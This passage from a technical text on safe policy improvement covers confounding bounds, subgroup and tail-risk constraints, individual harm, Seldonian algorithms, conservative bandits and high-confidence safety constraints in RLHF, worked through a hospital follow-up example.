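| Points for each risk factor, with the cost placed on cash bail instead of the flag | Nowhere | At every cost |
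| Table that turns the other scores into a bail recommendation | Only if a violent crime costs no more than one recommendation of cash bail | At higher costs |

The third row weakens the case for changing the flag. A flag harms an arrestee mainly by influencing the judge, who decides between cash bail and release on a signature. When the researchers counted the harm from the judge's actual decisions, they found no safe improvement unless they ignored sampling error. The assessment had little effect on what the judge did, so the benefit of removing flags was uncertain too. A county should therefore treat the new cutoff as an unproven proposal to investigate.

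The bail table was harder to improve because it always recommends cash bail for people with a high score on either of two scales. None of them received the other recommendation, so the additive assumption could not be used to estimate their outcomes under it. The method works better for rules that add several factors into one total, because people with the same risk factor then fall on both sides of the cutoff.

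### Hidden reasons for past decisions

When doctors or patients had unrecorded reasons for their choices, the analyst can limit how strong those reasons were. Let p(x) be the logging probability estimated from the records, and p(x, u) the true probability once the hidden factor u is also known. Kallus and Zhou use a limit of the form

1/Γ ≤ [ p(x, u) / (1 − p(x, u)) ] / [ p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ] ≤ Γ.

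The fraction compares the odds of treatment with and without knowledge of u. With Γ = 1, the hidden factor does not change those odds. With Γ = 1.5, a patient whose recorded characteristics suggest a 50 percent chance of intensive follow-up may have had a true chance anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

Suppose the doctors in version A chose each patient's follow-up themselves and may have relied on impressions they did not record. Of the high-risk patients on intensive follow-up, 22 percent were readmitted. The patients on standard follow-up may have been a different mix of people, but the limit means that any type of patient was at most Γ times as common among them. If they had received intensive follow-up instead, at most 22 × Γ percent would have been readmitted. By the same reasoning, at most 10 × Γ percent of the low-risk patients who lose intensive follow-up would be readmitted. Ignoring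 sampling error, the worst-case gain is

0.25 (0.30 − 0.22 Γ) + 0.05 (0.10 − 0.10 Γ) = 0.08 − 0.06 Γ.

At Γ = 1 this is 0.02, the gain estimated earlier. It falls to zero at Γ = 1.33 and reaches the limit of the hospital's tolerance at Γ = 1.5. A fairly modest hidden factor could therefore invalidate the whole case for the new policy.

Kallus and Zhou bound the importance weights. If W is 1 divided by the estimated logging probability, the true weight lies between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1). For any proposed policy, they find the weights in these ranges that make it look worst compared with the baseline. Finding these weights only requires sorting the records, because the worst case gives the highest weight to every record above some point in the order and the lowest weight to the rest. They then search for the policy with the best worst case.

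They tested the robust method on the hormone data, learning policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 women in the trial. The baseline was to treat nobody. The outcome was blood pressure, with an invented bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits. For moderate bonuses, policies that ignored hidden factors did worse than the baseline, while the robust method improved on it at moderate values of Γ. When the bonus was small, the robust method avoided harm by treating almost nobody. When the bonus was large, nearly everyone benefited from treatment, but the robust method treated too few women and did worse than the methods that ignored hidden factors.

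### Tighter bounds since 2025

Kallus and Zhou's worst case is more pessimistic than their assumption requires. In version A, with Γ at 1.5, each high-risk patient on intensive follow-up may have a true weight from 1.67 to 2.5. The worst case gives every success the lowest weight and every readmission the highest, which puts the success rate of intensive follow-up among all high-risk patients at 70.3 percent. But the average weight is then 1.85 instead of the correct 2, since these 250 patients represent 500. Requiring the correct average raises the worst case to 72.5 percent.

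*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the tightest bound that the assumption allows. The formula replaces the search for the worst weights, which can be unstable, and covers choices among more than two treatments. The paper also extends its results to improvement over a baseline such as the standard of care.

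In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived similar formulas for a policy's worst-case value and worst-case gain. Their method uses a doubly robust estimate and works with existing software for learning decision trees. They applied it to an American job-training study, where a method that ignored hidden factors recommended training for nearly everyone. As they allowed for stronger hidden factors, their policies became more selective, favouring people with more education but lower previous earnings.

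The opposite happened with Head Start, a preschool programme for disadvantaged children in the United States. The method that ignored hidden factors enrolled no children, while the robust method enrolled those with lower family incomes and less educated mothers. Allowing for hidden factors therefore doesn't always mean treating fewer people.

Optimising for the worst case doesn't always keep a new policy close to the existing one. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) optimises a policy's worst-case value rather than its worst-case gain over a baseline. As the study allowed for larger departures from its main assumption, the learned policies gave more people access to a programme, because the worst case for denying access deteriorated faster than the worst case for granting it. The policies also varied with the part of the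 data used for training. An organisation that has promised to do no worse than its baseline should optimise the worst-case gain, since a policy with a good worst-case value can still fall short of current practice.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) places a similar limit on hidden factors in sequences of decisions. These factors affect how patients move between states, so the limit applies to the odds of each transition.

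### An action nobody has tried

The hospital has no data on patients who received home visits, so assuming smoothness across patients cannot help. It needs an assumption that connects the new action to an old one. Suppose nurses who know both services judge that the success rate with home visits would be within five percentage points of the rate with intensive follow-up. In version A, 78 percent of high-risk patients succeed with intensive follow-up, so between 73 and 83 percent would succeed with home visits. Replacing standard follow-up, which works for 70 percent of them, with home visits would then raise the overall success rate by between 0.0075 and 0.0325.

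When there are many actions, an analyst can automate the same idea by describing each action's features, such as the number of contacts and the training of the staff, and estimating how outcomes depend on them. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this can be effective if the features are suitable, but that the features may also introduce new hidden factors. For example, home visits may have the same features as existing services but different effects if they would reveal problems that telephone calls never do.

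### Who should choose the assumptions

A 95 percent confidence level doesn't cover the possibility that Γ should have been 2 instead of 1.5, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. The person who chooses the assumptions can therefore decide whether a policy passes.

Jin and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, who should act on their prior beliefs about hidden factors. Hess and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or rules of thumb based on the data. Kallus and Zhou recommend comparing hidden factors with recorded ones. The analyst leaves out one recorded factor at a time, measures how much the odds of treatment change, and asks experts whether a hidden factor could matter as much.

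In the hormone study, leaving out any one of most factors changed the odds by a ratio of no more than about 1.2, although strong predictors such as age had a larger effect. A policy learned with Γ at 1.14 stayed safe for hidden factors up to 1.2, while one learned with Γ at 1.05 could do harm when the hidden factor's effect was between 1.1 and 1.2. The effects of known factors give experts a sense of scale, but they can't establish that the missing factor is weaker than age.

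Other evidence can sometimes help. In the job-training study, eligibility for training was random, but take-up was not. Jin and colleagues used the random eligibility to get a separate range for the effect of training. They then chose the smallest limit on hidden factors at which their own lower bound was no higher than the lower end of that range.

Calculating a break-even point is usually better than asking experts for a value of Γ directly. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) offers a general way to summarise in one number how far an assumption must fail before a conclusion changes. The hospital's break-even point in version A is Γ = 1.5. In version C, it is a drop of two percentage points in high-risk patients' success rate. Doctors and nurses can discuss whether a larger drop is likely without knowing any statistics.

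The team that developed the policy should calculate the break-even point, but it should not judge whether the true value lies beyond it, because it has an interest in approval. People who know how the past decisions were made can judge that better. They should record their answer before they learn which values would let the policy pass, just as drug companies must fix a non-inferiority margin before a trial. Officials who answer to both defendants and the public should decide how much worse a violent crime is than a flag, because knowledge of statistics or court procedure doesn't settle that question.

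Even independent experts can all make the same mistake. Before the hormone trial, doctors increasingly prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease, and many would presumably have agreed that the treatment did almost no harm to the heart. The hospital in version C would be relying on the same kind of assumption, with no records that could contradict it. Even if its experts agree, the hospital should first give intensive follow-up to a small, randomly chosen group of high-risk patients.

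## Harm that an average conceals

Suppose the hospital has settled every doubt about its records and knows that the new policy raises the success rate from 80 to 82 percent. That gain could combine a rise from 80 to 85 percent among the four-fifths of patients who live with someone and a fall from 80 to 70 percent among the fifth who live alone:

0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02.

Among 1,000 patients, the new policy would prevent 40 readmissions in the larger group and cause 20 in the smaller one. It still meets the usual requirement, even with a tolerance of zero, because total readmissions would fall by 20.

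Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a limit on the average loss still allows large losses if few enough cases suffer them, even when gains cannot offset losses. If the hospital counted only losses and required the average loss to be at most 0.01, just under 10 percent of patients could each lose more than 0.10.

An organisation that wants to rule out such harm needs a stricter requirement. The table lists four, and shows roughly how much data each needs compared with a test of the average on equally noisy outcomes. T is the average outcome among the worst-off 5 percent of cases, and η is the largest acceptable share of people harmed.

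| What must not get worse | Formula | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any named group | V_g(new) ≥ V_g(baseline) − ζ for every group g | 5 times as many for a group that is a fifth of the records |
| Any of several outcomes | V_k(new) ≥ V_k(baseline) − ζ_k for every outcome k | About a third more for two outcomes |
| The worst outcomes | T(new) ≥ T(baseline) − ζ | About 20 times as many |
| More than a few individuals | P(a person does worse under the new policy than under the baseline) ≤ η | Usually no number is enough |

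### Named groups

The hospital tests a group by calculating a lower bound on the difference in value from that group's records alone. It approves the policy if every group's bound is at least −ζ. In version A, with a true gain of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.01, a test of the average needed about 3,100 records for an 80 percent chance of passing. A group with the same gain needs that many records of its own. If the group makes up a fifth of the patients, the hospital needs about 15,500 records in total.

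Catching a harmful policy takes far fewer records. With 3,100 records, the policy in the opening example would pass a test of the average about 80 percent of the time, but it would almost never pass a test on the 620 patients who live alone.

Approving good policies takes a lot of data. If the hospital names five groups of equal size and the policy helps them all equally, it needs about 28,000 records for an 80 percent chance that all five tests pass. If the policy changes one group's care but not its success rate, that group alone needs about 27,000 records, which means about 137,000 in total because the groups are equal in size. But if the policy leaves a group's care unchanged, the difference is zero by definition and the group needs no test. The hospital can therefore reduce the number of records it needs by keeping the baseline policy for small groups.

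The hospital can use the full δ for each group's test, whereas it would have to divide δ among several candidates if it could adopt any one of them. The hospital approves a policy that harms one group only if the policy passes that group's test, which happens with probability at most δ, however many other tests there are. Dividing δ by five would raise the number of records needed from 28,000 to about 40,000.

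These tests protect only the groups that the hospital specifies. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, so 3,100 records would contain about three patients per combination, too few to test each one. The hospital therefore has to choose a few groups before it looks at the test records, preferably groups whose members have a particular reason to respond differently. For example, patients who live alone might qualify if intensive follow-up requires someone to drive them to the clinic.

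### Several outcomes

One patient's record can show readmission, death and the cost of care, so each outcome can be tested on the full set of records. Testing several outcomes still takes more records than testing one, because the new policy has to pass every test. Berducci and Grosu (2022) note in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a self-driving car may have to satisfy more than 200 requirements. If 200 tests were equally hard and their errors independent, an 80 percent chance of passing them all would take about 3.6 times as many records as an 80 percent chance of passing one.

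Berducci and Grosu give each safety requirement its own limit, so the user doesn't have to decide how many late arrivals are as bad as one collision. They record 1 when the system violates a requirement and 0 otherwise, so the average roughly measures the probability of a violation. They set no limit on comfort, which the system should improve only when safety and the main task allow.

Rare outcomes require many records to test because their tolerances must be small. Suppose 1 percent of the hospital's patients die within 30 days, and the hospital will accept at most one additional death per 1,000 patients. If the new policy in version A has no effect on deaths, the hospital needs about 34,000 records for an 80 percent chance of showing that the policy stays within this limit.

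### The worst outcomes

The average outcome among the worst-off share α of cases is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how a policy performs when things go badly. CVaR is of little use to the hospital when the outcome is only success or failure. At a success rate of 82 percent, the outcome is failure for all of the worst-off 5 percent of patients, as it was at 80 percent. CVaR is more useful for an outcome such as the number of days a patient spends at home in the month after discharge.

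To test it, the hospital can use the formula

T = max over b of E[ b − max(b − r, 0)/α ],

where r is the number of days at home and b is a cutoff. The best b is the cutoff for the worst-off share α, but any other b gives a number no higher than T. The hospital can therefore choose b from its search records, then use the test records to calculate a lower bound on the average inside the brackets, weighting them as before. A poor choice of b makes the bound more cautious but never invalid. The hospital also needs an upper bound on T for the baseline, and the two bounds must share δ.

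The test needs about 20 times as many records because only about one in 20 falls among the worst 5 percent. Strict bounds can require many more. Dividing by α multiplies the range of the data by up to 20, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires up to 400 times as many records.

A policy can pass this test while changing which patients do worst. If it prevented the bad outcomes of the 5 percent who do worst now but caused equally bad outcomes in a different 5 percent, T would stay the same.

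### Individuals

Here, a patient is harmed if they would have succeeded under the baseline but fail under the new policy. Suppose the hospital runs a perfect trial with an unlimited number of patients and finds success rates of 80 percent under the baseline and 82 percent under the new policy. Both of the following populations would produce that result.

| What happens to the patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
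|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under either policy | 80% | 62% |
| Succeeds only under the new policy | 2% | 20% |
| Succeeds only under the baseline | 0% | 18% |
| Fails under either policy | 18% | 0% |

The new policy harms nobody in population 1 and nearly one patient in five in population 2. The trial can't distinguish the two populations because each patient's outcome is observed under only one policy. Enrolling more patients would make the estimates of 80 and 82 percent more precise, but the share of patients harmed could still be anywhere from 0 to 18 percent.

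Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data can determine the exact share of people harmed only in extreme cases. For every recorded type of patient whom the two policies treat differently, at least one of the treatments would have to succeed always or never. Otherwise, the data give only a range. Let s₀(x) and s₁(x) be the success rates under the baseline and the new policy among patients with recorded characteristics x. The narrowest possible range runs from

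the average over x of max( s₀(x) − s₁(x), 0 )

to

the average over x of min( s₀(x), 1 − s₁(x) ).

The upper limit holds because a harmed patient succeeds under the baseline and fails under the new policy, so the share of patients harmed can't exceed the share who succeed under the baseline or the share who fail under the new policy. The lower limit holds because, if a group's success rate drops under the new policy, the share of the group harmed must be at least as large as the drop.

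Recorded characteristics can raise the lower limit on the share of patients harmed. In the opening example, patients who live alone are a fifth of the population and their success rate falls by 10 percentage points, so the new policy harms at least 2 percent of all patients. The upper limit is still 18 percent.

To lower the upper limit on the share of patients harmed, the hospital needs characteristics that predict the outcome well. Suppose a tenth of patients are so ill that only 10 percent succeed under either policy. The success rate for everyone else must then be about 88 percent under the baseline and 90 percent under the new policy. At most 10 percent of each group can be harmed, so the upper limit for the whole population falls from 18 to 10 percent. In a simulation by Kallus, the range for the share harmed narrowed from between 0 and 50 percent to a single value of 25 percent as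 seven recorded characteristics became better predictors.

Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly increased the share who found work within six months. Judging by the overall results alone, the change could have harmed nobody. When the analysis also used people's recorded characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been worse off. The analysis could not identify them individually, but Kallus suggests looking first at the types of people for whom the average effect was negative.

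The lower limit comes entirely from losses in recorded groups. If a policy gives each recorded group of patients the treatment with the higher success rate for that group, its lower limit is zero, and data of this kind cannot prove that it harms anyone.

### Whether individual harm should count

Kallus argues that harm to individuals matters even when the average doesn't fall. A change with no average effect may still hurt many people, which raises a question of fairness, and the harm may affect how those people behave towards the organisation later. Many doctors would also feel responsible for a patient who did not recover under the new treatment but would have recovered under the old one.

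The opposing argument is based on what anyone can know when the decision is made. If the records give no reason to expect a patient to differ from the rest, the new policy raises that patient's chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, so the patient has reason to prefer it in both population 1 and population 2. The two populations also produce the same number of readmissions, so no later observation could show whether a hospital was right to treat them differently.

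The disagreement affects the decision as soon as a hospital gives extra weight to harm it causes. Suppose it counts such a readmission as 1.7 times as bad as one it fails to prevent, and let h be the share of patients harmed. The policy's net benefit is then

(h + 0.02) − 1.7 h = 0.02 − 0.7 h.

This is positive if h is below about 0.029 and negative if h is above it. The trial results are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.18, so the hospital would be basing its choice on a guess about h.

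Assuming the worst would block almost every change. If a hospital required the upper limit on the share of patients harmed to be no more than 5 percent, it would have to reject a drug identical to its current one but sold under another name, because when both have a success rate of 80 percent, the upper limit is 20 percent. It is more sensible to reject policies that provably make some group worse off, and to treat a high upper limit as a reason to look for characteristics that predict who benefits.

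### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues generalised their method for high-confidence policy improvement into a framework for what they called Seldonian algorithms. The user describes each unwanted behaviour with a function g, which is positive when a policy shows the behaviour, and chooses a failure probability for it. The algorithm must then satisfy

P( g(policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

for each one. To forbid a loss among patients who live alone, for example, the hospital would set g to V(baseline) − V(new) − ζ for those patients.

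The usual design follows High Confidence Policy Improvement, except that the candidate must pass a separate test for each unwanted behaviour. It passes a test if the upper bound on g is zero or less. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the advantage for users, who can directly set a limit, such as a 5 percent chance of harm, instead of adjusting abstract penalty weights until the results look acceptable. Later work used the framework for fairness requirements in one-step decisions.

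A user can use this form to express losses within particular groups, on several outcomes or among the worst cases, because each can be estimated from the records. The share of individuals harmed doesn't fit, because there is usually no valid estimate of it to test. The framework treats "no solution found" as safe by definition, which is wrong if the user sets an absolute limit that the current policy already breaks.

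Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, combined the framework with safe policy improvement. The user gives each outcome a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum while keeping every outcome within ζ of the baseline:

P( V_k(new) − V_k(baseline) > −ζ for every k | records ) > 1 − δ.

If the user chooses bad weights, the new policy may pursue the wrong goal, but it should not make any of the outcomes much worse.

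They built two versions. The first extends the SPIBB method that gives each state a budget for departing from the baseline, and also requires that the new policy's actions in every state look no worse than the baseline's on each outcome. The second uses importance weighting and tests each of the d outcomes separately at δ/d, which is stricter than necessary for a single fixed candidate. Like the 2015 algorithm, it compares each bound with an estimate of the baseline's value and ignores the error in that estimate.

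Satija and colleagues tested both on 100 random ten-by-ten grids. The policy had to reach the opposite corner quickly while avoiding pits, which filled about 30 percent of the squares. An ordinary algorithm that maximised the weighted sum often made one of the two outcomes worse than the baseline, however many records it had. A method that checked each outcome in the estimated environment, without allowing for error, also failed often when it had few records. The two safe versions kept their failure rates below the permitted 10 percent with 10 to 2,000 recorded attempts, though the SPIBB version failed more often with a looser budget.

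These experiments support the SPIBB version better than its theorem does. The theorem limits the loss on each outcome to ε v_max / (1 − γ), where ε is the budget and v_max is the largest possible value. With γ at 0.99, even the smallest budget tested, 0.01, allows a loss as large as v_max.

They also used the records of 20,954 sepsis patients and measured two outcomes. The first was survival, scored at the end of the stay as +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died. The second was a penalty of 10 each time a policy chose a treatment that doctors had used fewer than 10 times for patients in that state.

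| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weight on survival only, no safety limits | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Weight on survival only, SPIBB version | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, no safety limits | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights, SPIBB version | 86.8 | 2.5 |

With all the weight on survival, the ordinary algorithm doubled the use of rare treatments, while the SPIBB version stayed close to the doctors' choices. But the SPIBB version with equal weights satisfied both limits and had a much higher survival score. By these estimates, the survival-only SPIBB version therefore failed to find a better policy that its limits allowed.

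The estimates are doubtful. If stays lasted about 14 steps, as in the AI Clinician's Boston data, a policy with no deaths would score about 87, so a score of 97.7 would be impossible unless the policy also made stays much shorter. Satija and colleagues warn that their results do not mean the policies are ready for intensive care.

The treatments the policies chose are more convincing evidence, because comparing them doesn't depend on estimating how many patients would survive. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. The ordinary algorithm recommended the drug in 562 of those states, compared with 93 for the SPIBB version with equal weights.

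### Language models trained on human feedback

A language model is also a policy, with a user's prompt as the case and the model's response as the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model that scores responses, then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. In Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, developers use two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. They maximise the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit, but the method gives no probability that the limit will hold.

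*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a Seldonian test. During training, the method, HC-RLHF, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so the model is trained toward a stricter limit than the real one. The trained model then answers prompts set aside for the test, and the cost model scores the answers. The developers release the new model only if a Student's t upper bound on its average cost is within the real limit. Otherwise, they can keep the previous model.

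The test needs no importance weights or overlap because a developer can give old prompts to the new model and score its responses immediately, whereas a hospital can't try a new treatment on past patients. With 4,000 prompts and δ at 0.1, the bound is about 0.02 standard deviations above the average.

In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of no failures in 30 trials would be about 4 percent, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate was within the limit and passed the test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject a candidate that broke the limit.

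Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits on a larger model, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest. Another language model compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. Chance alone would produce a difference in harmfulness at least that large about 6 percent of the time.

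The guarantee covers only the score from the cost model, and a limit on that score may not have a clear meaning. The training of the cost model depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt:

P(response 1 is more harmful) = σ( C₁ − C₂ ),

where C₁ and C₂ are their costs and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to both costs changes nothing, so the comparisons can't establish which score separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF has additional training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, but still used zero as the threshold for harm. A limit relative to the existing model would avoid this problem, because the developer could run both models on the same prompts and test the difference in their costs.

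The additional terms don't always work either. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out that five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or harmful. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score into the harmful range when the alternatives are even safer. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to particular words. For example, it classified a refusal to help someone obtain government data as harmful, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

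Their replacement, a classifier trained on labels alone, matched human judgements about 92 percent of the time. This is still far too imprecise for a strict limit, because if the classifier flagged 1 percent of a model's responses as harmful, the true share could be as high as 9 percent.

Training makes such errors more dangerous because it rewards responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. HC-RLHF uses the same cost model for training and testing, so testing on new prompts alone won't reveal these errors. Developers should have people judge the responses in the final test. If reviewers found 1 percent of 4,000 responses harmful, the upper bound on the true rate at δ = 0.05 would be about 1.3 percent.

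HC-RLHF also limits only the average cost, so many very harmless responses can offset a few dangerous ones. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim for the stronger condition that costs above any given level be no more common than under a reference model. But their training formula adds up the parts of the distribution where the new model's costs are lower and ignores the parts where they are higher, so a model could satisfy it by becoming slightly less harmful in 90 percent of responses and much more harmful in the worst 10 percent. They report that their models gave less harmful responses than Safe RLHF's while remaining about as helpful, but a developer would need to test the worst responses separately to check that they had not become more harmful.

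Language models also make it possible to test for individual harm, at least prompt by prompt, because a developer can see what both the old and the new model do with the same prompt. Entesari and Fazlyab measure how much less likely a model has become to give a known safe answer since it was retrained for a new task. They require that

(share of safety prompts where the loss exceeds τ) ≤ α,

with τ at 0.1 and α at 0.05. A loss of 0.1 on their logarithmic scale means the safe answer has become about 10 percent less likely.

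The share of prompts with losses above a threshold can't guide training directly, because it jumps whenever a prompt crosses that threshold. The researchers therefore use a smoother and stricter limit. With their main settings, the average loss must be at most 0.005, counting any improvement as zero. This enforces the original limit, because if more than 5 percent of prompts had losses above 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005. The researchers tested the method by retraining three models on data in which many examples were harmful, and report that it consistently did better than existing defences.

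Their limit applies to the safety prompts used in training and gives no confidence level for new ones. A developer could add one by running both models on several hundred new prompts and calculating an upper confidence bound on the share where the new model does worse.

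## Collecting missing data and watching the policy after release

The hospital in version B has few records of high-risk patients on intensive follow-up, and the hospital in version C has none. To get them, either hospital must depart from its baseline for some patients before it knows whether the change is safe. The requirement still applies while the hospital collects these records.

### Using the tolerance to collect records

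Changing one patient's follow-up can turn at most one success into a failure, so if the hospital changes the follow-up for a share ε of its patients, the success rate falls by at most ε. This limit holds with certainty, whatever effect the change has, so it uses none of the failure probability δ.

In version B, the hospital could raise the share of high-risk patients on intensive follow-up from 2 to 4 percent. High-risk patients are half of the population, so this changes the care of 1 percent of all patients and can't worsen the average outcome by more than 0.01, which is the hospital's tolerance. The number of records needed to approve the full change against the original baseline then falls from about 135,000 to about 69,000, according to the earlier sample-size formula. With an accurate outcome model, it falls from about 32,000 to about 17,000.

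The hospital can move slightly more patients to intensive follow-up if it takes into account the success rate of standard follow-up. Only 70 percent of high-risk patients succeed with standard follow-up, so moving a randomly chosen one to intensive follow-up reduces successes by at most 0.7 on average. The hospital can therefore increase the share of high-risk patients receiving intensive follow-up to almost 5 percent and stay within the tolerance. In version C, where nobody receives intensive follow-up, the same reasoning allows the hospital to start with nearly 3 percent of high-risk patients.

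The hospital must select the additional patients at random, so that unrecorded reasons don't affect the choice, and must record the probability of selection. In version B, about ten extra patients a year would receive intensive follow-up. Because they would bear all the risk, the hospital should ask for their consent, as it would in a trial.

At 1,000 discharges a year, collecting 17,000 records still takes 17 years, so the hospital needs to increase the share of high-risk patients who receive intensive follow-up as evidence arrives. For example, once the records show that intensive follow-up lowers a high-risk patient's chance of success by at most ten percentage points, the hospital can give it to an additional 20 percent of high-risk patients, instead of 2 percent, and stay within the tolerance.

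### Conservative bandits

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between actions in which the decision-maker sees only the outcome of the action taken. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 percent below its usual revenue at any time. They require

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) t μ₀ for every t,

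where μ(a) is the average reward of action a, μ₀ is the average reward of the baseline action, and α is the share that the company is willing to lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes these steps for each new case:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the average reward of each action.
2. Pick the action whose interval has the highest upper end, since it may be the best.
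3. Calculate what the budget would be after taking that action, valuing every new action, past and proposed, at the lower end of its current interval.
4. Take the action if this budget is zero or more. Otherwise, take the baseline action.

Suppose a hospital applies this to high-risk patients, with a success rate of 0.70 under standard follow-up and α at 0.1. The floor is 0.63 per patient, so each patient on standard follow-up adds 0.07 to the budget. An untried treatment has a lower end of zero, so the first patient to receive it uses 0.63 of the budget. The hospital must therefore treat nine patients with standard follow-up before it tries the new treatment. To limit the loss to one percentage point, it would have to treat 69 patients with standard follow-up first.

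If the treatment works, the lower end of its interval rises and later trials use less of the budget. The algorithm also revalues all the earlier trials, which frees some of the budget they used. Once the lower end passes 0.63, further trials add to the budget. But the calculation assumes that each outcome arrives before the next decision, and the hospital has to wait 30 days. The hospital could count each pending case as a failure until its outcome arrives.

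Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm satisfies the constraint in every round. They measure its cost by the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. After n rounds with K alternatives, the regret is at most of the order

√(nKL) + KL / (α μ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. An ordinary bandit algorithm has the first term too, so the second is the price of protecting the baseline. Halving α doubles this price, but it barely grows with the number of cases. A simpler plan, in which the company builds up its whole budget before trying anything new, instead multiplies the regret limit by about 1/(α μ₀), or 20 when α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an added cost of order K/(α μ₀).

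The experiments used simulated rewards, with a baseline action worth 0.5, one better alternative and three worse ones. With α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually performed nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm. Another algorithm, which had to satisfy the constraint only at the end, had less regret but broke it in the early rounds. A hospital can't accept that, because later successes don't help the patients it treated first.

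Conservative UCB has a milder form of the same problem. Its constraint applies to the running total of reward, so good results with earlier patients allow the algorithm to try riskier treatments on later ones. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, which requires the expected reward to reach the required share of the baseline's in every round. A hospital could then try a new treatment only if it were similar enough to known ones for the analyst to predict an acceptable result.

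Other papers extend the idea to more realistic settings. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers cases that differ from one another, and its method can learn the baseline's reward from data if it isn't known in advance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards actually received instead of their averages, which suits a company that relies on actual revenue to cover its expenses. But it assumes that the baseline action always gives the same known reward, which isn't true of any hospital's baseline.

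Guaranteeing no loss against the baseline is harder for sequences of decisions. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no learning algorithm can guarantee that its reward will never fall below what the baseline would have received, and that a policy's reward from a particular state may be far from its long-run average. If an experiment in the first week leaves a patient worse off, returning to standard follow-up in the second week may not restore the usual chance of success.

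Recent work limits the total loss instead of allowing a fixed share of every reward to be lost. According to *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), Müller and colleagues (2025) kept the expected total loss relative to the baseline below a constant regardless of the number of cases, so the average loss per case shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Their result requires the baseline to give every action a positive probability, so the hospital in version C would have to begin with random trials whose losses stay within its tolerance.

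### What a certificate assumes about the future

When a policy passes its safety test, the result applies to the conditions in which the hospital collected the records. It applies to next year's patients only if three things stay the same.

The population must be similar. In version A, with the success rates used earlier, the new policy's gain falls from 0.02 to 0.008 if a fifth of patients are high-risk instead of half. The hospital can correct for this because it records the risk group, but it can't correct for unrecorded changes within that group, for example if the milder high-risk cases start going to another hospital.

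Staff and patients must also respond as they did before. The baseline in version A gives intensive follow-up to 300 patients in 1,000, while the new policy gives it to 500. If the same nurses do the work, each patient gets less of their time. If this lowers the success rate of intensive follow-up from 78 percent to below 72 percent, the new policy does worse than the tolerance allows. We can't tell whether that will happen from records made when the nurses had fewer patients. Doctors who learn that a high-risk label brings extra care may also start giving the label to more patients. In Dane County, judges who rarely saw a violence flag might take each one more seriously.

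The outcome must also keep measuring the same thing. If the hospital starts treating returning patients in an observation ward without formally readmitting them, its success rate will rise even though patients are no healthier. Such a change can hide a harmful policy, particularly if it affects one kind of follow-up more than the other.

### Gradual change

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak et al., 2020) found in experiments that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones, and can make algorithms that ignore them more likely to deploy unsafe policies. Testing a new policy on the average of several years ignores these slow changes.

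Suppose a new policy's estimated gain over the baseline was 0.06 three years ago, 0.03 two years ago and zero last year. The average gain is 0.03, but if the trend continues, the policy will do worse than the baseline by 0.03 next year. Chandak and colleagues designed an algorithm whose guarantee assumes that performance follows a smooth trend, so a policy can be judged by its predicted future performance instead of its past average.

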